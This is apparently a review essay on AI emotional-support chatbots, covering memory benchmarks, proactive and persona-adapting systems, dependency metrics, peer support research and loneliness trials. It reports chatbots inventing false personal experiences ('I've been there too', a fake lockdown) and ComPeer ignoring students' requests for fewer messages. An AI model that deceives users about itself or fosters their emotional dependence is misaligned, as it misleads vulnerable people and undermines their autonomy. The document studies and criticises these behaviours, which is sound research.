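Unlike a question such as "What is her sister's name?", a distressed person's message rarely specifies what a system should look for. *ENPMR-Bench* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether a system can work out what an upset user needs and find a memory that meets the need. The researchers used language models to write 1,872 short dialogues in Chinese, each built around one stored memory that counts as the right answer.

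Fu and colleagues took their list of needs from the psychologist Abraham Maslow and worked with experts to decide which memories suit each need. When a user is lonely, the system should recall a relationship. When they doubt their own worth, it should recall a past success or a person who values them. When they feel lost, it should recall a goal, a strength or a success, and when they are tired or hungry, something they like.

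Most memory systems search by similarity. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, and the search returns the memories closest to the user's latest words. The best of four such models ranked the right memory first in 9.5% of cases and in the top ten in 46.4%. The method fails because the most helpful memory may share no subject with the complaint. If the woman says that nobody at work would notice if she left, the closest memories are about her job, but the one that would help might be about the neighbour who sat with her in hospital.

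Large language models did better when they could choose from a short list of memories on the right topic, but they still picked the right kind only 49% to 53% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step raised this to 58% or 59%. They tended to mistakenly remind lonely users of their achievements instead of the people in their lives, and their replies to lonely users got the lowest empathy scores of any group.

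In one dialogue, a designer called Lin Xiao has shown environmental photographs at a charity event, and some of the audience were dismissive. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had to choose a memory itself, it told him that he was not fighting this battle alone but did not name any supporters. When the researchers gave it the right memory, it reminded him that Professor Zhang appreciated his work and suggested talking to him. The second reply is better partly because it encourages him to talk to another person.

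Human raters scored DeepSeek-V3's replies 4.23 out of 5 for empathy when the model chose which memory to use and 4.63 when the researchers supplied the right one.

The retrieval figures probably exaggerate the problem, though. Only one memory counts as correct, as with the single strategy labels in ESConv, even though a different one might have comforted the user just as well. The researchers also required the model to bring up a memory in every reply, so the test can't measure tact, although friends often help by not mentioning something painful they remember, such as a miscarriage or a bankruptcy.

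Models also have difficulty using what they know about a user. Ye, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *EmoHarbor*, built simulated users from 100 real-world profiles, with three model agents acting out each user's inner reactions. They tested 20 language models with these users and found that the models wrote good empathetic replies but consistently failed to fit their support to the individual.

### Making contact first

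A chatbot usually waits for the user to write, while a friend may call because they remember that today was the exam. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *ComPeer*, built a chatbot that tries to do this for university students under stress. It works in three steps:

1. When the student has sent nothing for five minutes, a language model goes through the conversation for events such as a deadline, an illness or a low mood, and picks a time later that day to ask about each one.
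2. At midnight, the system reviews what it learned about the student and uses this to plan the next day's messages.
3. When a message is due, the system writes it using peer support strategies, the earlier conversations and an invented character, by default a fellow student.

In a week-long trial with 24 Chinese students, half used ComPeer and half used a version that replied only when they wrote to it and had no event detector, schedule or nightly review. Stress, measured with a standard ten-question scale, fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them. The average rating of relief was 4.77 out of 7 in both groups.

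The groups differed only in how some ratings changed. Relief rose by about 0.12 points a day with ComPeer and fell by 0.02 a day with the other version. Ratings of the advice also improved with ComPeer, but the students' sense that it was doing all it could to help them fell by 0.15 points a day, compared with 0.02 in the other group. One student said he had come to take its care for granted. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because each group had only a dozen people, the trial lasted seven days, and the researchers looked for trends in eleven ratings. Both groups used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether either version lowered stress.

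The students talked to ComPeer more, mostly because it wrote to them. They started an average of 7.8 conversations themselves, compared with 10.6 in the other group, and had another 11.9 after ComPeer contacted them. Judged by usage alone, this would be a success, but it could equally mean that the students had less reason to reach out when they wanted to talk.

Of the 202 messages ComPeer sent unprompted, 124 were about its own invented life, such as its breakfast, its seminars and a trip to sing karaoke. The other 78 asked how the student was. Students tended to like these more (5.60 versus 4.95 out of 7), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Some students enjoyed the stories. Others felt worse when the chatbot said it was studying hard, and one kept getting invitations to play basketball, which he disliked.

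ComPeer's rule for adjusting how often it sent messages also went wrong, because it treated any reply as a sign that the messages were welcome. When busy students replied to ask for fewer messages, ComPeer still sent the next one as planned.

Like the models in single conversations, ComPeer reassured users far more often than it reflected their feelings. It used affirmation and reassurance in 42.8% of its messages and reflected feelings in 1.8%. One student said that it encouraged her to face challenges when she needed empathy. It remembered her exam but still gave the same kind of support each time.

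### Changing the chatbot's character

ComPeer kept the character it started with, but in *AutoPal*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2024) let the chatbot's character change to suit the user. Cheng had also led the work on MultiESC.

When the user mentions something about themselves, AutoPal gives its own character a matching detail. If the user is a programmer, the chatbot might become a software engineer. The system first checks the new detail against everything it has already told the user, so that it won't claim to be married after saying it was single. Every four turns, another model rewrites the whole character to make it fuller and closer to the user. Cheng and colleagues trained the system on pairs of characters that GPT-4 extracted from ESConv, using only conversations in which the supporter disclosed personal information more than twice. They assumed that these supporters suited the people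 they were helping, although the crowdworkers were paired for a task.

Three graduate students compared conversations between a chatbot and a simulated seeker, played by GPT-3.5. They judged that AutoPal created a stronger bond than GPT-3.5 without a character in 85.9% of cases. But on an automatic measure of personalisation, most of the gain came from having a character of any kind. The score was 2.88 with no character, 3.06 with a fixed character of a professional counsellor and 3.11 with AutoPal's changing character.

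The sample conversation shows how AutoPal creates this bond. A user who is lonely in the pandemic mentions a lockdown and asks, "how about you?" The chatbot answers that it is in lockdown too, and that this is a good opportunity to bond with family. Earlier ESC systems accidentally copied false self-disclosures from their training data, but AutoPal produces them by design, here in answer to a sincere question. The user may never find out in one conversation that the answer is false, but over a year the chatbot has to keep its story consistent.

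Cheng (2025), in *Towards Emotional Support Conversational Systems with Goal Awareness*, tested this with a benchmark called SeaBench. In one part, a model played a character whose description grew in six stages from about 1,200 words to 2,000, and answered questions about it at each stage. All the systems answered more than 90% of the questions correctly at first, but got worse as the description grew. Searching for the relevant details before answering slowed the decline but did not stop it.

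In another part, the model added details to its character and then talked about itself to a simulated new friend, once as the old character and once as the new one. Judges scored the consistency of the two conversations from 1 to 3, where 2 means that the accounts do not quite contradict each other but would be odd in one person. Human judges gave GPT-3.5's written descriptions 2.95 for consistency, but gave what it said about itself only 1.58. The best system scored 1.66. In one example, the chatbot first described a life of daily routines and deadlines, and later said that it liked to be spontaneous. The most common cause of inconsistency was models making up details that were not in the description.

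Cheng tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and current models would probably do much better. But their stories would still be untrue, and a user might mind more on learning that the fellow programmer they had confided in for months never existed. AutoPal also says that its system was not tested in realistic long-term use, and its conversations averaged 23 turns.

### Feeling better and coping better

All these systems aim to bring the user back or make them feel closer to the chatbot. Wang and colleagues argue that the field should also ask what the user can do without the chatbot. In July 2026 they looked at how often researchers already ask this.

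In one study, researchers coded a random sample of 91 preprints on emotional support, empathetic dialogue, mental health chatbots and AI companions published since 2019. Sixty of these built or evaluated a system, and 57 of the 60 aimed mainly to make the user feel better. Two combined this aim with building the user's abilities, and one trained peer counsellors. Comfort or validation appeared as a method in 59 papers, problem-solving in three, support for self-efficacy (a person's belief that they can manage) in two, and helping the user connect with other people in none. Only one of the 60 mentioned a risk such as dependency or loss of autonomy.

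None of the 91 papers measured whether users became more capable, and none followed users over time. Twenty-one covered several sessions, but Wang and colleagues counted these separately from long-term studies.

They used AI models to code the papers from titles and abstracts alone. Abstracts have little room for anything beyond the main result, so the audit will have missed follow-ups or warnings that appear only in the full text, and the zeros are less certain than they look. The overall picture is still believable, because a team that had followed users for six months would almost certainly mention it in the abstract.

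Wang and colleagues also recoded 300 supporter messages from ESConv, with 100 each from the early, middle and late parts of conversations.

| What the message mainly does | Share of 300 messages |
|---|---|
| Makes a generic suggestion | 22.0% |
| Encourages contact with other people | 10.0% |
| Supports self-efficacy | 6.7% |
| Offers another way to see the situation | 4.0% |
| Sets a boundary or deals with safety | 0.3% |
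| Validates or comforts | 15.3% |
| Explores, informs, self-discloses or does something else | 41.7% |

Wang and colleagues group the first five rows, which total 43.0%, as relevant to the user's capabilities. About half of that is generic suggestions, which may do little to build a lasting skill. A supporter who says "Maybe talk to your manager" tells the woman what to do, while one who asks "What worked the last time you had to ask him for something?" reminds her that she has done it before. Without the suggestions, the share is 21%. The figure for boundaries comes from a single message, so it shows only that such messages were rare.

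No human checked these labels. AI models coded 40 of the messages in four passes, two of them by the same model. The passes agreed fairly well on the three broad groups (an average kappa of 0.72) and less well on the ten detailed labels (0.63). The models could agree and still be wrong if they made the same mistakes about what counts as supporting self-efficacy.

To explain why relief is not enough, Wang and colleagues describe the user before each conversation k with two quantities:

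sₖ = (eₖ, cₖ)

Here eₖ is the user's passing emotion, and cₖ is a set of four lasting capabilities: regulating emotions, coping actively with problems, making decisions they stand by, and feeling connected to other people. The state before the next conversation is

sₖ₊₁ = Φ(sₖ, dₖ, εₖ)

where dₖ is the conversation, εₖ is whatever else happens to the user in between, and Φ is the unknown rule by which these combine. A chatbot can improve e in every conversation while c gets worse, which Wang and colleagues call the comfort trap. If it tells the woman every evening that she is strong and will get through this, she may sleep better each night and keep putting off the conversation with her manager.

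They also prove that scores taken during conversations cannot reveal such a trap. For example, two chatbots could have identical conversations with her and each lower her distress from 4 to 2 every week, while her ability to cope, which starts at 5 on a scale of 0 to 10, rises by 0.2 a week with the first and falls by 0.2 with the second. After ten weeks, her ability to cope would be 7 with the first chatbot and 3 with the second, but every score from the conversations would be the same. The proof requires only that such a case is possible. Studies of repeated use are needed to find out whether any real chatbot erodes people's ability to cope.

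Wang and colleagues propose measures that could answer it. One is the share of upsetting episodes that a person takes to the chatbot:

dependency = N(chatbot) / [N(chatbot) + N(alone) + N(other people)]

If the woman had ten bad evenings in a month and turned to the chatbot on six, handled three herself and called a friend on one, the figure would be 0.6. They caution against reading it by itself, since 0.6 may be an improvement for someone with no one to call.

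Another measure records, for each important decision, whether the person freely asked for or accepted the guidance, whether their own goals shaped it, and whether they weighed it up before acting. Each answer is 0 or 1, and the decision's score is the product of the three. If the woman asks for help with a message to her manager, explains that she wants fixed hours more than extra pay, and edits the draft, the decision scores 1. If she sends the draft unread, it scores 0. Under this definition, a person can rely heavily on a chatbot and still make their own decisions.

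A system would then try to give the best support it can while keeping dependency below a maximum and independence and social connection above a minimum. Wang and colleagues do not say what these limits should be, and want users, clinicians and affected communities to help set them. They accept that comfort is sometimes the right response, especially to a sudden or uncontrollable event. They are more worried about people who keep going over the same fear, because repeated reassurance can reinforce that habit.

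Wang and colleagues' model includes the end of the relationship, which single-conversation tests ignore. A company can replace or withdraw a chatbot at any time. They cite studies in which users reacted to losing one with something like grief, and another in which advance warning softened the reaction. They recommend that developers give notice and help users move to other support.

Wang and colleagues have not yet built a system that follows their proposed framework, and they expect that one might bring slightly less immediate relief. If so, it would tend to lose the side-by-side comparisons that the field relies on.

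### What AI companies publish about emotional reliance

Many people seek emotional support from general assistants not built for it, so the companies' rules matter as much as the design of research systems. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing the character and conduct it wants from its Claude models. Under it, Claude may give emotional support to someone who relies on it, while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. The general test for reliance is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Anthropic also wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person is, someone we return to because they add to our lives and not because we feel compelled.

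In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on respecting real-world ties to its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Under this section, the assistant should support people's connections with others, even when a user thinks of it as a companion, and avoid language that could encourage isolation or emotional reliance. Both companies' rules are hard to reconcile with the approach of ComPeer and AutoPal, whose designers treat a closer bond with the chatbot as a goal.

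In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. The company also tested models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations involving emotional reliance. By its automatic scoring, an updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 97% of them, compared with 50% for the previous version. OpenAI said it would make emotional reliance part of its standard safety testing for new models.

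The company chose hard cases, so the 50% does not describe ordinary use. The test also covers only the model's replies, while Wang and colleagues want researchers to measure longer time spans as well. A reply that urges a lonely user to call a friend would pass whether or not the user does.

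## Reciprocity and shared experience in peer support

If the woman whose manager cut her shifts does call a friend, the friend may have lost hours herself the year before. She may remember which charity gave her a grant for the rent, and next winter she may be the one who calls. No choice of support strategy can give a chatbot that history. This is the starting point of the argument that ESC does not carry over to support between peers, which has four premises:

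1. Peers both give and receive help.
2. A peer's standing as a helper comes from having lived through something similar.
3. The relationship lasts, and it connects the person to other people.
4. ESC makes one speaker the helper and the other the seeker, and judges the result by one conversation.

If all four are true, ESC leaves out much of what peers do. To conclude that this makes anyone worse off, we must also assume that mutual help, shared experience and lasting ties are part of what makes peer support work.

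### Giving as well as receiving

*I Said Things I Needed to Hear Myself* (Sim and Choo, 2025) reports interviews with 20 trained peer supporters in Singapore. They had worked in schools, community groups and online services for between six months and more than ten years. At least 13 had been through burnout, anxiety, depression or suicidal thoughts, often as teenagers. Several saw volunteering as a way to pass on help they had received, or had once needed and not found. One woman, who began volunteering after a diagnosis, said that giving time to people who needed to talk also helped her cope.

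The clearest case of help going both ways began when a supporter befriended a young woman who was retaking her school exams, got on badly with her family and had an unwanted pregnancy that nobody else knew about. The supporter took her to find help. Many years later, when the supporter was going through a divorce, the younger woman cleared a room in her own home and offered it to her. ESC has no strategy for offering someone a room, and a rating taken after the pair's first conversation could not have recorded help that came years later.

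In these interviews, though, supporters mostly did not exchange help with the same person. They had received care from friends, therapists or kind acquaintances, and later gave it to somebody else. On a text line or in a school programme, one person is on duty and the other has the problem, much as in ESConv. Reciprocity therefore describes friendship and mutual-aid groups well, but is a poor description of many services that call themselves peer support. ESC's fixed roles resemble those in such services fairly closely, unsurprisingly, since Liu and colleagues modelled their tutorial on 7 Cups.

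The supporters also described techniques that resemble ESC. The woman who was later offered the room said she had to soothe people's feelings and wait for the right moment before giving advice, because otherwise nothing would sink in. Liu and colleagues set out a similar order, with comforting before action, so a strategy planner at least addresses a problem that human peers recognise.

Peer support can exhaust the people who give it. One supporter went over each word three or four times, found this draining and felt empty afterwards. Others described burning out, and one volunteer on an anonymous text line called the work "not rewarding at all". The interviews may understate how often this happens, because people who volunteer to be interviewed about helping probably enjoy it more than those who have quit.

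Sim and Choo (2026), in *I'm Not Able to Be There for You*, look more closely at this burden. The participants' details and many of the quotations match those in the 2025 paper, so this seems to be a second analysis of the same interviews and not independent evidence. Sim and Choo found that supporters mostly had to decide for themselves when to be available, how involved to get and when to call in a professional. One programme let supporters describe their state by colour, so that someone having a "red" day could ask a colleague to take over a session. Another volunteer said the staff could offer little more than a reminder to look after herself.

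Some people prefer a chatbot because it doesn't get tired and they owe it nothing, so they can complain about the same thing every night without feeling that they are burdening a friend. But the interviews suggest that giving help can also be good for the giver, and an exchange with a chatbot offers no opportunity for that. Sim and Choo did not measure the supporters' wellbeing, so the only evidence for this benefit is what the supporters said about themselves.

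### What a shared past adds

In *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"*, Goel, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied how peers use their own experience when replying to people who care for relatives with Alzheimer's disease and other dementias. They read 1,000 replies, half from a Reddit community and half from ALZConnected, a forum hosted by the Alzheimer's Association, and identified seven kinds of personal story. They then had three language models answer the forum posts in the style of a peer, and read about 200 replies from each model.

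| Kind of story | Share of human replies | What a caregiver might say | What the models tended to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dealing with care services | 25.7% | Which questions to ask a care home about staffing and medication | Advice to contact a professional |
| Grief and endurance | 19.3% | How they mourned a mother who was still alive | An acknowledgement that this is heartbreaking |
| Advice from experience | 18.2% | How a pill organiser ended the doubt about missed doses | General next steps |
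| Shared experience | 16.0% | That they went through the same with a parent | That many caregivers feel this way, or a false claim to have been there |
| Relief from guilt | 6.6% | That they felt guilty about choosing a care home and later saw it was no failure | Reassurance that the caregiver is doing their best |
| Setting limits | 5.8% | How they realised they could not go on alone | Encouragement to rest and seek support |
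| Warnings | 4.7% | That turning off the stove had not been enough | The name of the risk, without a story |

A reply could contain more than one kind of story, so the shares are only a rough guide.

Some of these stories matter because they contain details a leaflet would leave out, such as the relative who found another way to use the stove. Others matter because of who tells them. It is kind of anyone to say "You haven't failed", but a caregiver has more reason to believe it from somebody who made the same decision and has lived with it since.

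Word counts showed the same difference. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 4.2% of the human replies, compared with 1.7% for Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), 0.9% for MedGemma, a medical model from Google, and 0.2% for GPT-4o mini. The human replies also contained more than twice as many words about the past. Together, the models used words such as "feel" about four times as often as the humans did. The models named the caregiver's emotions, while the humans more often described what had happened in their own families.

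Goel and colleagues did not ask caregivers which replies helped, so the study shows what peers offer but not how much it helps. They also studied dementia care, where experience matters more than usual because the care is long, confusing and often a source of shame.

Singapore's peer support programmes do not always require supporters to have had any particular experience. Some of the people Sim and Choo interviewed counted friends, juniors and acquaintances as peers, and a lecturer told one of them that she was doing the wrong kind of peer support. The idea that a peer's standing comes from a similar past therefore holds better for a dementia forum than for a school scheme in which trained students listen to other students.

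### Lasting ties and wider networks

Some supporters in the Singapore interviews described long relationships, including one who talked with the same anonymous person online for almost two years. Several said that people needed time before they would confide in anyone, and that suicidal thoughts often came up indirectly or only once there was trust. A test that ends after one conversation can't include what people would say only in later ones.

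But other participants had volunteered for a single event or one school year, so not all peer support involves a lasting relationship either. Continued contact can also be hard to interpret. One supporter said the best feedback was when people called again with news, because it showed that they trusted her. When a user keeps returning to a chatbot, researchers worry that it may be a sign of dependence. Because the behaviour is the same, telling trust from dependence takes some knowledge of the rest of the person's life.

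The pattern of connections among members of a peer community also seems to affect what help they get. In Li's comparison of Chinese mental health communities, replies were more concentrated on a few members in the forums and spread more evenly in the chat groups. This difference partly accounted for the larger share of informational support in the forums and the greater companionship in the chat groups. People who want company may also be more likely to join a chat group, so the pattern of replies may not be the cause. Still, an ESC conversation has only two speakers, so it cannot produce either pattern.

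Using a chatbot doesn't necessarily cut a person off from these networks. Huang and colleagues found that Reddit users discuss with other people the support they get from AI companions, and those people may endorse or challenge it. The woman with the reduced shifts could show a forum what the chatbot told her about her manager, and someone there might say the chatbot was wrong.

The last premise, that ESC fixes the roles and scores one conversation, accurately describes the 2021 task and most tests since. It is also the easiest to change. Researchers have already given chatbots memory, had them message users first and invented lives for them to talk about. But an invented life does not give a chatbot a real past, and self-disclosure is the strategy that most depends on having one.

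### Self-disclosure by a machine

Self-disclosure makes up about 9% of the supporters' messages in ESConv, and a model trained on them will learn to write it. If disclosure helps because of what it adds to the conversation, such as warmth or an invitation to say more, a machine's version might work too. But if it helps because the person seeking support learns that someone else got through a similar problem, a machine's version works only while that person believes it.

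In *Emotional Support from AI Chatbots*, Meng and Dai (2021) tested the effects of reciprocal self-disclosure by a chatbot. In an online experiment, participants talked with a chatbot or human partner about something that was causing them stress. The partner gave emotional support, disclosed something in return, did both or did neither.

Emotional support reduced stress and worry because participants saw the partner as supportive, and this effect was stronger when the partner was human. Adding self-disclosure to emotional support reduced worry further. But a chatbot that only talked about itself reduced stress less than a chatbot that gave no response to the participant's stress.

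These results suggest that self-disclosure is partly a conversational move that works in combination with support and can backfire alone. Many ESC systems choose one strategy per reply, so selecting self-disclosure leads the model to write the kind of message that did worst in the experiment, unless the wording also comforts the seeker. The experiment dates from 2021, before chatbots could write fluent personal stories, and it measured stress and worry around a single conversation.

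*I'm Hurt Too* examines chatbots that respond to a user's troubles with troubles of their own. It reports that these disclosures affected users' trust by changing how empathetic the chatbot seemed, whether users felt acknowledged, and how well they thought it could solve problems. Users also felt relief, but they found it harder to feel close to the chatbot, because they had firm ideas about whether a machine can have feelings and because something almost human can be unsettling.

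Neither result addresses the objection that the story is false. In Goel and colleagues' study, Llama sometimes told caregivers "I've been there too". Some replies in the study also included "many caregivers have shared with me", which is less obviously untrue because it suggests only that the model has listened to caregivers, not that it has been one. "Many caregivers feel this way" would give the same comfort without inventing a source.

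The researchers had asked for replies in the style of a peer, which invites claims of personal experience. They do not report how often Llama made such claims. GPT-4o mini had the same instruction and generally avoided them, so the problem is not inevitable. All three models were small or old by 2026.

Goel and colleagues argue that a false claim of experience is more than a matter of style, because in a peer community "I've been there" works as a credential. Suppose a chatbot tells the woman that its manager backed down when it asked for fixed hours in writing. She may decide to risk an argument at work because of something that never happened. A human peer telling the same story from experience could be wrong about how her manager would respond, but the story would be true.

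They suggest that a system should instead help people find real caregivers' stories, shared with the tellers' consent and clearly sourced. This would preserve the information and most of the credibility, but the teller would not be there to answer questions about what happened next, as they might be on a forum.

### Support that needs no shared past

Some of what peers do may not depend on their own experience. Goel and colleagues suggest that a machine can honestly tell someone that their feelings make sense, that others feel the same and that they are doing their best, but that it cannot provide the sense of being understood by someone who has been through the same thing. They place finding meaning, recovering from guilt and having company in grief in between, since a system might help a person reflect on these things but cannot have lived through them. This proposal is reasonable, but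 the study did not test it.

Some evidence suggests that people may benefit from confiding in a chatbot. In Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*, researchers summarise work in which people confided in a partner they believed to be either a person or a chatbot. They disclosed as much in both cases and felt similar immediate benefits. If much of the benefit comes from putting a trouble into words, the listener's own experience matters less. The researchers cautioned that talking to a chatbot will not always be as beneficial as talking to a person.

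The experiments that favour AI compared it with strangers, so they provide little evidence about shared experience. Shi and colleagues, for example, had participants rate each kind of listener on emotional support, lack of judgment, confidentiality and quality of advice. None of these ratings covers whether the listener had been through something similar.

### Groups of AI agents

A support group gives a person several people to talk to at once. In *From Dyads to Groups*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2026) asked whether a group of AI agents could do something similar. In each of three experiments, participants recalled one problem that made them angry and one that made them afraid, and discussed each in a text chat for at least five rounds. The agents ran on GPT-4o and had neutral names such as "Agent 1". Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 whether they felt better, felt more able to cope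 and had fewer negative feelings about the problem, and Hu and colleagues averaged the three ratings.

| Experiment | Agents in the chat | Average helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One | 4.83 |
| 1 | Two | 5.39 |
| 2 | Two | 4.91 |
| 2 | Three | 5.33 |
| 2 | Four | 4.92 |
| 3 | Two, with no set roles | 4.82 |
| 3 | Two, one for comfort and one for information | 5.01 or 4.90, depending on which was Agent 1 |
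| 3 | Two, both for comfort | 4.59 |
| 3 | Two, both for information | 4.30 |

In the first experiment, participants rated two agents 0.56 points more helpful than one, about a third of a standard deviation (p = 0.006). They also felt more connected to two agents, and a statistical analysis attributed about 0.35 of the 0.56 points to this. They trusted one agent about as much as two, so trust does not explain the gap. Connection may be the reason, but participants rated it in the same questionnaire as helpfulness, and people who enjoyed the chat may have rated both highly.

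The second and third experiments are weaker. Increasing the number of agents from two to three or four made no significant difference. Hu and colleagues took the third as support for their view that the mix of roles matters, but the differences between the five versions were not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.087).

Only the first experiment compared a group with a single agent, and the later two cast some doubt on its result. Pairs of agents with no set roles scored 4.91 and 4.82 in the later experiments, almost the same as the single agent's 4.83 in the first. The comparison is rough because different people took part each time, but it suggests that the gap between a group and a single agent may be smaller than 0.56. Most participants also gave two ratings, one for each problem, and the analysis treated these as ratings from separate people, which makes the results look more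 certain than they are.

To avoid repetition, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o write both agents' messages together and then displayed them under two names, so the participants who felt more connected were talking to one model playing two parts. This finding is useful for making a chat feel more supportive, and the method costs almost nothing to run.

Hu and colleagues note that people in human support groups often benefit because each member both gives and seeks help. Their chats supply more voices, as a peer group would, but only the participant has a problem to work through. The experiments had no human group for comparison. They also measured how helpful the chat seemed right after it ended, so they cannot show a lasting benefit.

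### AI help for human peers

Another reply to the non-transfer argument is that AI need not replace the peer. If a volunteer writes the messages and a model helps with timing and wording, the volunteer's experience stays in the conversation. Sim, Lee and Choo (2025), in *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?*, tried this with 12 trained peer supporters. Each chatted for about half an hour with a distressed client played by GPT-4o. After each client message, GPT-4o also offered the supporter three possible replies: an open question, an empathetic response, and reassurance or information.

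Nine of the 12 used the suggestions. They edited suggestions 21 times, combined several 9 times and sent one unchanged 6 times. Some said the suggestions helped when they were stuck. Others found them generic, too late or too emotional for early in the conversation. Reading three options while replying was also extra work.

Six mental health professionals, most of them counsellors, then reviewed recordings of two chats each. They praised the supporters for paraphrasing and for affirming the client's feelings, but often criticised them for giving advice before they understood the problem. This worried them most when the chat contained hints of danger, such as the client's remark about wanting to "escape from all these". They judged that 10 of the 12 chats would have been too mentally demanding for the client. One supporter's messages sounded so scripted that a counsellor wondered whether a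 person had written them.

The experts' comments show that self-disclosure is not always helpful, even when the experience is real. One supporter told the client "I am just like you too" and said that they would find people to talk to about their worries. An expert thought this missed how low the client was feeling. The same expert praised another supporter who mentioned their own ways of coping without taking over the conversation. A second expert recommended short "I" statements over full personal stories. Strategy control tries to teach skills like choosing when and how much to disclose, and human peers could use help with these skills too.

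However, the experts were applying professional standards. Sim and colleagues point out that quick advice and talking about oneself can be ordinary forms of care between peers, especially in Singapore, where people often express distress indirectly. When the simulated client asked how the supporter was doing, two experts took this as a sign that the client was too eager to please, though it would be good manners between friends.

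The experts rated the suggestions 4.1 out of 7 on average for fitting the principles of peer support, and in a few chats they thought an unused suggestion was better than what the supporter wrote. All 12 supporters had access to the suggestions, so the study can't show whether having them improved the support. It also had no real seekers, and several experts thought the simulated client was implausibly easy to calm.

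The supporters in the 2025 interviews also wanted a limited role for AI. Some would welcome drafts they could edit, and one suggested summaries of earlier conversations. Four thought that AI could help people with mild troubles. One put the limit at about three out of ten, because people in greater distress would "see the letters but won't be reading". Six warned against relying on AI in emotionally complex conversations.

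Sim and Choo (2026) add that help with wording can leave a volunteer with more responsibility. If a suggested reply hurts somebody, the volunteer who sent it has to deal with the consequences, even though a model wrote it. They propose that systems should also support the volunteer, for instance by detecting harassment, suggesting a break or arranging for a colleague to take over.

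## Trials of chatbots against human peers

Peers can offer things that a chatbot can't, but it takes a trial to show whether people end up better off. *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Ruo-Ning Li, 2025) reports a trial that compared the two directly. Li's team at the University of British Columbia recruited 296 first-semester students, since many people at that stage have left their friends and family behind and not yet made new friends. The team registered its plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

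### A fellow student, a chatbot or a journal

The researchers randomly assigned each student to text another first-year student, text a chatbot called Sam, or write a single sentence about their day, every day for two weeks. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that students in both chat groups had to send at least one meaningful message a day and exchanged eight to ten on average.

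Everyone completed the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a standard questionnaire about experiences such as feeling left out, before the study and again on day 15. They also answered a short survey each day. The figures for loneliness below come from 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, and most of the rest from an interview with Li, Hepburn's *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*

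| Outcome | Fellow student | Sam | One-sentence journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in loneliness after two weeks | About 9% | About 2% | About 2% |
| Feeling isolated | Improved | No improvement | Comparison group |
| Positive mood | Improved | No improvement | Comparison group |
| Negative mood | Improved | Improved | Comparison group |
| Carried on in an optional third week | 33% | 14% | 3% |

Students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal, and texting a person had a similar effect. But this relief did not lead to less loneliness two weeks later.

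In their accounts of the trial, UBC, 404 Media, Hepburn and Petrova do not report an effect size in standard deviations or the number of students who dropped out. The percentages are a poor substitute for an effect size because they depend on where the scale starts. On a 20-question scale that runs from 20 to 80, a fall from 40 to 36.4 is 9%. If the same answers were scored from 0 to 60, the fall would be from 20 to 16.4, or 18%.

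If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 99 students. A trial of that size has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a moderate difference of 0.4 standard deviations and will often miss a smaller one. Sam may have had a slight benefit that the trial could not detect, although the average decreases in the Sam and journal groups were about the same.

Pairs of students had an advantage over the chatbot because they had met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting. They were also more likely to keep texting, partly because one keen student can draw a partner back into the conversation.

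### What kind of chatbot Sam was

Sam ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The researchers told it to "listen actively and show empathy" and to be a positive, supportive friend. They based these instructions on research into how good friends behave, such as by validating feelings, sharing in good news and asking follow-up questions. Computer scientists at the University of Pennsylvania gave it a memory so it could, for example, ask about a barbecue a student had mentioned three days earlier.

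Li's description of Sam does not include a strategy planner or any step in which the model outputs a strategy before its reply. Sam was a generic empathetic chatbot with a memory. Some of its instructions resemble support strategies, but they don't control when the model uses each one, and without that control models tend to overuse a few. The trial is therefore direct evidence about generic empathy in repeated conversations, but not about strategy control.

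The researchers had a GPT model rate about 2,000 daily conversations. Sam's messages scored higher for empathy and engagement than the students' messages to each other, so a lack of empathy in the wording does not explain Sam's result. The students, however, expressed less empathy towards Sam than towards a fellow student. In UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, Li suggests that people may need to give care as well as receive it, and that with a chatbot "you never have the chance to give something back".

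This explanation fits the case for reciprocity in peer support, but the trial did not test it, because it did not compare students who could give support with students who could only receive it. A fellow student also shared the experience of starting university, could suggest going to an event, and might become a friend. A third of the students in the human group swapped contact details. Any of these could explain the fall in loneliness.

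The students were also not very lonely to begin with, and the trial did not select them for a particular problem. They were peers in the sense of equal standing, and did not need to have experienced the difficulties their partners faced. The trial therefore tested companionship more than help with a crisis. UBC adds that students have many chances to meet people, so a chatbot might do more for an isolated person, such as an elderly adult.

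### A week or a month with a chatbot

Other researchers have found that companion chatbots do reduce loneliness. In one of several experiments in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), 314 people completed seven days of 15-minute chats with a caring chatbot built on GPT-4, while another 362 only answered questions about loneliness each day. On a 100-point scale, the chatbot users' loneliness averaged 36.6 before a chat and 30.7 after it. Their scores after chatting were also about 5.5 points lower than the other group's.

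The difference between the groups did not grow over the week. Loneliness fell from day to day at least as fast among the people who never used the chatbot as among those who did. The researchers suggest that the daily check-in itself may have felt caring. Each chat therefore seems to have brought some relief, but there is little sign that it accumulated. More people dropped out of the chatbot group (23%) than the other group (14%), though the result held when the researchers included the dropouts.

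In a separate experiment, a single 15-minute chat with a chatbot lowered loneliness by 6.8 points, compared with 7.1 points for a chat with a human stranger. This agrees with the UBC result for negative mood. A chatbot can match a stranger in one short chat, and the difference may only appear after days of contact.

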